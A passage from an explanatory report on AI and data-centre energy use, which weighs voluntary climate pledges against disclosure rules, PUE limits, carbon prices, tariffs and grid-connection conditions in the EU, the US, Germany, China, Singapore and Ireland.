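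With only 11 participants, the study is too small to estimate how common any practice is. Sampatsing and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and the network of Accenture, the consulting firm that took part in the research, and ten of them were native Dutch speakers. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, before coding agents became widespread, so practices may have changed since. Participants may also have exaggerated their efforts to look responsible, which would make their practices seem better than they are. People with no interest in sustainability were probably less likely to take part.

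### Evidence from other voluntary programmes

Researchers have studied voluntary environmental programmes in other industries for decades, often with better data than anyone has for AI. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the data centre pact in that a trade association ran it and large companies joined. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that, among American chemical companies, members had reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties for breaking its rules.

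A later study used a stronger method to account for differences between members and non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used factors that made companies more likely to join but didn't directly affect their pollution. From data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that companies used membership to improve their reputation while doing less to reduce pollution.

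Government-backed energy and climate programmes have done somewhat better. In 2011 William Pizer, Richard Morgenstern and Jhih-Shyang Shih matched American factories that joined two early climate programmes with similar factories that did not. They concluded that the programmes cut spending on fuel and electricity by at most 10%, and probably by less than 5%. A cut that size is worth having, but AI companies' electricity use can grow by more than that in two months.

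Audits seem to help companies cut pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, had reduced their pollution more than comparable uncertified facilities. The standard requires outside auditors to check a company's procedures but doesn't limit pollution itself. If the same is true of data centres, a pledge that includes independent checks should achieve more than one without them.

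Few people notice when a company misses a climate target. In 2025 Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu published a study of 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% failed and 31% stopped mentioning them. The companies that failed suffered no significant loss in share price or reputation, although many had gained favourable publicity when they announced their targets.

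The 60% success rate doesn't mean that targets caused those companies to cut emissions, because companies can choose targets they already expect to meet, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020. Large technology companies attract much more attention than most companies in the study, so they may find it harder to drop a target quietly. Still, these studies are a good reason to expect voluntary promises to have small effects unless someone checks them and failure has consequences.

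### Pressure from staff, critics and shareholders

Kunkel and colleagues argue that even a promise made for marketing can give employees leverage, because they can ask managers to honour it. Amazon employees have tried to use this leverage. The company announced its Climate Pledge in September 2019, one day before a staff walkout over its climate record. The timing suggests that employee pressure helped produce the promise, though Amazon may already have been preparing it.

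Getting Amazon to go further has proved harder. Bhuiyan reports in *Google undercounts its carbon emissions, report finds* that in 2025 shareholders voted down employees' proposals asking the company to disclose more about its emissions and the climate impact of its data centres. Employees and environmental groups also asked Google, Amazon and Microsoft to commit to no new gas plants for their data centres.

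Public promises also give critics a standard for judging companies. When Kairos Fellowship accused Google of undercounting its emissions, it took most of its figures from the appendices of Google's own reports, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google faces allegations of undercounting its carbon emissions*. Google replied that it followed the GHG Protocol and that a third party had checked its figures. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* used Google's reports to question the company's claim that it had helped others avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions. More than half of that total came from Google Earth Pro's role in choosing sites for renewable projects, which was estimated from interviews with business partners.

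In September 2025, state attorneys general challenged several technology companies over their renewable energy claims. *AG Letter to Tech Companies* (2025) argues that buying unbundled certificates does not reduce emissions, and notes that Microsoft had decided to stop buying them. Microsoft made that change seven months before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Such challenges can make companies more careful, but a company can also avoid them by making fewer claims, which would give the public less information and would not reduce emissions.

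Shareholders have had little success in forcing companies to disclose more. Proposals for more disclosure about Alphabet's climate plans and water use failed at its 2026 annual meeting, ESG Dive reports. Investors also filed a proposal asking Meta to explain how it would meet its climate commitments despite AI's growing demand for energy. The proposal's text, in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, says that emissions from Meta's data centre energy use had risen 223% since 2019 and that the company's energy demand had delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska.

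These proposals asked for reports, not emissions cuts, so even a successful vote would have had a limited effect. Their failure is also weak evidence of what most investors want, because Alphabet's founders and Meta's chief executive hold shares with extra votes that give them a majority of the votes in their companies. A climate proposal can't pass without their support, even if most other shareholders vote for it.

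### Do promises delay regulation?

Critics of voluntary promises worry that governments will delay regulation because of them. Emissions can then end up higher than they would have been without the promise, even if the company keeps it. Suppose a law would cut an industry's emissions by 20% for ten years. If a voluntary pledge delays the law by three years and cuts emissions by 5% in the meantime, the average cut over the decade falls to 15.5%.

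The European pact is mixed evidence for this concern. It did not prevent the European Union from requiring data centres to report their energy use. In June 2025 the pact's chair, Pullen, said that "the era of self-regulation has passed", and the pact stopped requiring its own audits. *New Era For Climate Neutral Data Center Pact* (Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, 2025) explains that members would instead use the reports that European law requires, which avoids doing the same work twice.

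The pact continues to advise regulators and says that it has influenced existing and planned European rules. That influence could improve measurements, since operators know how their data centres work, but it could also make the rules easier to meet. In *CNDCP Recommendations on the Draft Delegated Act on EU Data Centre Rating Scheme* (2026), the pact asked the European Commission to reconsider very low PUE thresholds, such as 1.1, in its planned rating system. It argued that further improvements become harder at that level and that climate affects what a site can achieve. Both points are true, but Google's average is already below 1.1, so at least some operators can meet the threshold.

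## Do disclosure rules and legal limits achieve more than pledges?

A law can cover companies that would never sign a pledge, and governments can punish those that break it. Governments have tried three kinds of instrument on AI and data centres:

| | Examples | Who must comply | Enforcement | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, EU data centre database, California's SB 253 | Model developers, data centre operators, large companies | Possible fines | Some new data, much of it confidential |
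| Limits | German, Chinese and Singaporean rules on PUE | Data centre operators | Fines, surcharges or refusal of permission | Stricter conditions for new sites, but some building moved abroad |
| Prices and grid conditions | EU carbon market, Ohio's data centre tariff, Irish connection rules | Power plants and large electricity users | Electricity bills or refusal of a connection | Far fewer applications for power in Ohio |

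Almost all of these rules apply to buildings or companies, not to individual AI models. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that required developers to publish the energy their models use for inference.

### The AI Act's energy clause

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, to keep technical documentation that includes a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*.

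The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and expects to use its formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

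Only the authorities can demand the energy figures, and they must keep them confidential. Researchers, journalists and customers have no right to see them, so the clause can't help anyone choose a more efficient model today. It may help the Commission write better rules later.

The act also contains little about inference, which probably accounts for more than half of a widely used product's energy use. Ebert and colleagues point out that the act lists the energy figure under information about a model's "process for development", which seems to exclude energy used after release. However, MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarises the duty as covering both training and operations.

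Developers that sign the European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, agree to record the computation their models use for inference. This is an improvement, but Patterson and colleagues' data from Google showed that computation is a poor indicator of energy use. Signatories can also leave the code and show compliance another way. Most large developers have signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not cover energy documentation.

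In April and May 2026 the Commission consulted developers on how to measure energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the answers could also support an energy and emissions label for AI. So far, the act has produced no public figures or documented savings.

### Europe's data centre database

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres of 500 kilowatts or more must report their energy and water use, power usage effectiveness (PUE), reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy to a European database. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that only about 770 had done so by April 2026, 36% of those required to, and that the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, the database had reliable figures for fewer than three in ten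 of the sites required to report.

Some of the errors were obvious. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* cites Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, who found sites that reported using more electricity for their computing equipment than for the whole facility. Some countries submitted no data. The Green Web Foundation wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for operators that didn't report.

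Operators that reported said 87% of their sites' energy was renewable. That share includes certificates, and operators with good results were probably more willing to report, so it is weak evidence about the grid power that European data centres use. Compliance may have improved since. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an official who said that half of the 770 sites covered by the rules had reported this year. The new rate is uncertain because 770 is the number of sites that reported earlier, not the number required to report.

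The public can see only national totals. In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the same clause, which would make all information about individual data centres confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the Commission added it to the final text almost word for word. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and in May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

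This secrecy matters because public reporting has worked in other industries. Sorabh Tomar found in 2023 that American industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% after a federal programme began to publish them. One likely reason is that companies could compare their plants with their rivals'. In 2021 Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that British companies that had to report their emissions cut them by a similar amount relative to other European companies.

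These results are better than those researchers have found for most voluntary programmes. But both studies mainly cover factories and power plants, which burn fuel themselves. An 8% cut is also small compared with the growth in AI companies' electricity use.

### A rating from A to G

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that will make some information about individual sites public. Data centres above 500 kilowatts will get a label from A to G that covers energy, water, waste heat, clean power and flexibility. The first labels are expected in 2027, after a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The Commission plans to evaluate the scheme by the end of 2028.

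Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, stresses that the EU scheme sets neither a cap on electricity nor a minimum efficiency. A data centre can therefore keep running with a poor grade, though the grade could still influence customers and local councils if it reflects something they care about.

The label's treatment of clean power may weaken it. Mereu says an operator can earn a good mark with annual certificates even if its site runs on coal or gas power at night. An earlier draft set time and place conditions for certificates, according to Arthur Cox's *Data centres EU consults on regulation for rating sustainability*, but the adopted version requires neither hourly nor seasonal matching. The label would then have the same weakness that the GHG Protocol is trying to fix in market-based accounting.

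### Company reports and model labels

While the EU was adding rules for data centres, it was cutting back its rules for company sustainability reports. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive originally covered large companies with more than about 250 employees. Under changes agreed in December 2025, it applies only to those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The EU has therefore narrowed the only law that companies in a Dutch interview study by Sampatsing and colleagues had clearly noticed. Six of the 11 participants said the original directive had encouraged sustainability reporting, mainly in larger companies, while only one reported any influence from the AI Act, which did not yet apply when the interviews took place in 2024.

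California, by contrast, has passed a law, SB 253, that requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, wherever they occur. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reports that the law starts to take effect in November 2026 and will cover newer AI companies such as Anthropic.

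The first reports from AI laboratories may show little, because emissions from rented computing can count as Scope 3, which the law doesn't require companies to report until 2027. California's other transparency law for AI, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, but it doesn't require them to disclose energy use.

The federal government is no more demanding. Ebert and colleagues describe its approach as deregulatory because it has stopped enforcing federal climate disclosure rules, sped up permits for data centres and tried to override state AI laws.

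Customers would learn more from a label on each model than from a company's annual total. The AI Energy Score gives models one to five stars for the energy they use on a standard task, much like the label on a refrigerator. In its December 2025 results, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much energy with reasoning on as with it off, partly because they generated hundreds of times more tokens.

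Developers of closed models can run the AI Energy Score test on their own machines and submit the results without releasing the model. The largest developers have shown little interest, so participation is lowest among the companies whose models people use most. Ebert and colleagues, two of whom (Gamazaychikov and Luccioni) helped develop the score, want the EU to require such a label on chatbot websites. The benchmark handles one request at a time, so a compulsory version would need a second test with realistic batches of requests.

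### Which companies disclose most

The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao compared what the four largest companies publish, as reported in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026):

| Rank for transparency | Strengths | Gaps or weak results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meta | Only company to report water used to generate its electricity | Emissions rose 45% in 2025 |
| 2. Google and Microsoft (tied) | Google has strong data on energy efficiency; Microsoft now reports power and water for individual sites | Google gives no companywide figure for water efficiency |
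| 4. Amazon | Best reported water efficiency | Doesn't report its electricity use |

The ranking measures disclosure rather than performance, so Meta came first even though its emissions grew fastest. Generating Meta's electricity used about 24 times as much water as its data centres used directly, which shows how much the other companies leave out. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold the companies responsible for that water, but he thought the question was legitimate.

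Model developers as a group disclose even less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* assessed thirteen developers and found that they shared little or no information about the environmental impact of building and running their models. Axios notes that no law requires companies to publish many of these figures, and that there is no common standard for those they do publish. Voluntary reporting therefore lets each company choose the measures that make it look best.

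### Limits on data centres

Germany, China and Singapore go beyond disclosure by setting requirements for the buildings themselves. Governments issued the national rules below between 2023 and 2025. The last row shows thresholds on which the Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026.

| | PUE, new sites | PUE, existing sites | Clean electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.2 for sites opening from July 2026, within two years | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2027 |
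| China | 1.25 for large sites, 1.2 in national computing hubs | National average below 1.5 by the end of 2025 | Over 80% for new sites in the hubs |
| Singapore | 1.25 at full load for the latest allocation | Goal of 1.3 at full load within about ten years | At least 50% for the latest allocation |
| EU, under consultation | Below 1.3 by design, below 1.4 within three years of opening | Below 1.5 by 2030 | 100% by 2030 |

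Germany's Energy Efficiency Act applies to data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. New ones must reuse at least 10% of their energy as heat, rising to 20% for those that open from July 2028, with exceptions where no heating network can take the heat. The reused heat can replace gas in nearby homes, which gives developers a reason to build near towns, but reusing it doesn't lower a data centre's electricity use.

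Fines under the German act go up to €100,000, which is small compared with the roughly €44 million a year that a 50-megawatt data centre spends on electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Operators can also meet the clean power rule with certificates. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires, so some operators may have delayed investments in the hope of weaker rules. The limit for new sites has applied only since July 2026, so it is too early to measure its effect.

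China relies on planning and local prices. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme steers data centres toward western regions with more renewable power. In 2021 Beijing announced a surcharge of 0.2 yuan per kWh for data centres with a PUE above 1.4 and 0.5 yuan for those above 1.8. The surcharge rises with consumption, so a large operator can't dismiss it as easily as a fixed fine. Ebert and colleagues note that China doesn't require public reporting, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. The IEA estimates that the country's data centres still used 15% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

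Singapore has the strongest means of enforcement because its government decides who may build data centres. No European regulator has this much control over a country's supply. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. In 2022 it invited companies to compete for a limited amount of capacity, on condition that their sites had a PUE of 1.3 or less, and the following year it chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts. A second round, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 megawatts on stricter terms. Developers must therefore design for efficiency from the start.

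The EU may follow with minimum standards, which the Commission plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says a 24-month study that began in early 2026 will support the proposal, so the study is due to finish after the proposal appears. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. It is preparing a voluntary agreement to speed up the expansion, according to a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

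### Why a PUE limit doesn't reach the model

PUE doesn't depend on whether a data centre's computing equipment does anything useful. A data centre that answers simple questions with a huge reasoning model can have a better PUE than one that uses a small model for the same work.

An operator can even break a PUE limit by saving energy. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year for computing and 20 for cooling and other overheads, which gives a PUE of 1.2. The company switches to models that need half as much computing. Computing energy falls to 50 gigawatt-hours, while overheads fall only to 13 because some equipment runs whatever the load. Total use drops from 120 to 63 gigawatt-hours, but the PUE rises to 1.26, which is above Germany's limit for new data centres.

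A PUE limit can also save only part of the overhead. If European data centres cut their average PUE from 1.5 to 1.3, they would use 13% less electricity for the same computing, but Mereu cites a projection that their consumption will grow by 68% between 2024 and 2030. The limit is still worth having for inefficient sites, but companies like Google already meet it and could double their computing without exceeding it.

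The EU's rating scheme has a similar gap. Uptime Institute complains in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the April draft did not address the efficiency of computing equipment. Singapore published a standard for efficient servers in 2025, which covers this equipment more directly, but even a very efficient server can run a wasteful model.

### Carbon prices and electricity tariffs

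A carbon price applies to all of a data centre's electricity, including what the chips use. In the EU, power plants must hold an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and they pass much of the cost on to customers. A data centre that buys power from a gas plant can't avoid this cost by buying certificates from an old wind farm.

Singapore taxes emissions at 45 Singapore dollars a tonne from 2026, which adds about 1.8 Singapore cents per kWh at its grid's average emissions per kWh. China's carbon market also covers power plants, but plants get most allowances free in proportion to their output, so it raises electricity prices less. The United States has no national carbon price, though California and several north-eastern states charge power plants for their emissions. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of carbon prices on data centres.

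New American electricity tariffs aim instead to stop other customers from paying for power lines and plants that a data centre reserves but never uses. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments, starting in 2027, for Dominion Energy's largest customers.

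The Ohio tariff had a quick effect. AEP Ohio said that demand in its queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after developers had to accept the new terms. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative and would never have used any power, so the actual saving is less than 17 gigawatts. But the smaller queue gives planners a more realistic forecast, and they may build fewer gas plants as a result.

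Minimum payments can also weaken the reason to save electricity. An operator that has reserved 100 megawatts for a data centre pays for at least 85. If more efficient models cut its use from 80 megawatts to 60, the minimum payment stays the same, so the operator would have a strong reason to fill the spare 20 megawatts with more work.

### Faster connections for flexible data centres

Data centres that can reduce their demand for a few hours a year are easier to connect, because grid operators have to build enough capacity for the busiest hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power.

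Some AI data centers can temporarily cut their power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing work that could wait. Google signed agreements with two American utilities that year to reduce its machine learning work when the grid is under strain.

In Texas, a 2025 law, SB 6, requires sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect from 2026 to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to consider national rules for connecting large users, with faster treatment for those that agree to reduce their demand when asked.

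Flexibility helps the grid but doesn't lower AI's total energy use. If the 76 gigawatts ran at half power on average, they would use about 330 TWh a year, one and a half times what all American data centres used in 2025. Faster connections would therefore increase total consumption. They could reduce emissions per kilowatt-hour if developers no longer needed gas turbines on site. But a data centre that switches to diesel generators whenever the grid is short of power could worsen local air pollution.

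European rules on grid connections are often stricter. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. Data centres' electricity use across Ireland still rose by 10% in 2024, probably because sites that already had connections kept adding equipment. In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced the halt with conditions. A large new data centre must provide generators or batteries that match its demand, and within six years it must match at least 80% of its annual consumption with additional renewable power from Ireland. The renewable rule is tougher than Germany's because certificates from old plants abroad don't count, but much of the required backup will probably run on gas.

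According to To Vima, Denmark temporarily halted new large connections in 2026 after a surge in applications, and Lombardy, in northern Italy, steers data centres toward former industrial land and away from farms and protected areas. These rules can, within months, change where companies build, whereas a disclosure rule may take years to influence anyone.

### Objections to stricter rules

**Companies can avoid one country's limits by building in another.** While Singapore restricted new data centres, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Capacity there, including planned sites, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 by 2024. Johor's cheaper land and power also attracted developers. Generating electricity emits about 750 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh in Peninsular Malaysia, against about 400 in Singapore. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year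 would therefore cause about 660,000 tonnes of emissions in Johor and 350,000 in Singapore, a difference too large for better cooling to offset.

Governments can avoid this problem by regulating the models offered in their markets instead of the data centres on their territory. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model is trained or run, so moving a data centre to another country doesn't remove the duty to document energy use. Ebert and colleagues also want developers to disclose where they process requests from each region, which would show whether they were moving work to places with dirtier power. A developer could still withdraw its model from Europe, but few would give up such a large market to avoid publishing an energy figure.

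**Energy data could reveal trade secrets.** A competitor that knew a model's energy per request might be able to estimate its running costs and profit margin. Ebert and colleagues reply that nobody could work out a company's design from its total energy use, because the total depends on so many factors, including batch size, caching, chips and cooling. Their argument is convincing for technical designs but less so for costs, especially since they also want companies to publish their number of daily queries.

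An annual total for each product, published some months late, would reveal much less and would still fill the largest gap in the public data. Ebert and colleagues consider this option but warn that outsiders couldn't verify a single total. Auditors could check the details in private, as they do with financial accounts. Companies' behaviour also weakens the case for complete secrecy. Google has published its energy use per prompt, and Microsoft, which asked the EU to keep data on individual sites confidential, now publishes power and water figures for some of its sites.

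DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes minimum standards because the EU doesn't yet have several years of reliable data. A badly chosen limit could force an operator to waste money, or to save electricity by using scarce water. But the data are poor largely because most operators didn't report, so if governments waited for complete data, operators could delay a limit by ignoring the reporting rules.

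Large operators already meter their electricity to pay their bills and plan capacity, so reporting it should take them little extra work. The burden is heavier for a small company with an old building and no sustainability staff. Germany uses size thresholds and gives existing sites a few years' notice, which is a sensible way to address this.

**The metrics are out of date.** PUE can get worse when computing becomes more efficient, and it favours cold places. The industry group CCIA objects that the EU's scheme ignores such differences (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). The Commission says the rating should make it easier to compare data centres in the same region. Using it that way would partly answer the objection about climate.

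Useful work per kilowatt-hour would be a better measure than power usage effectiveness (PUE), but a translated page, a working program and a minute of video have no common unit. Regulators could instead require companies to report each site's total electricity use and test each model's energy use on standard tasks, and keep PUE as a check on cooling. This would reveal growth in electricity use even when PUE is falling, and identify models that use more energy than others for the same task.
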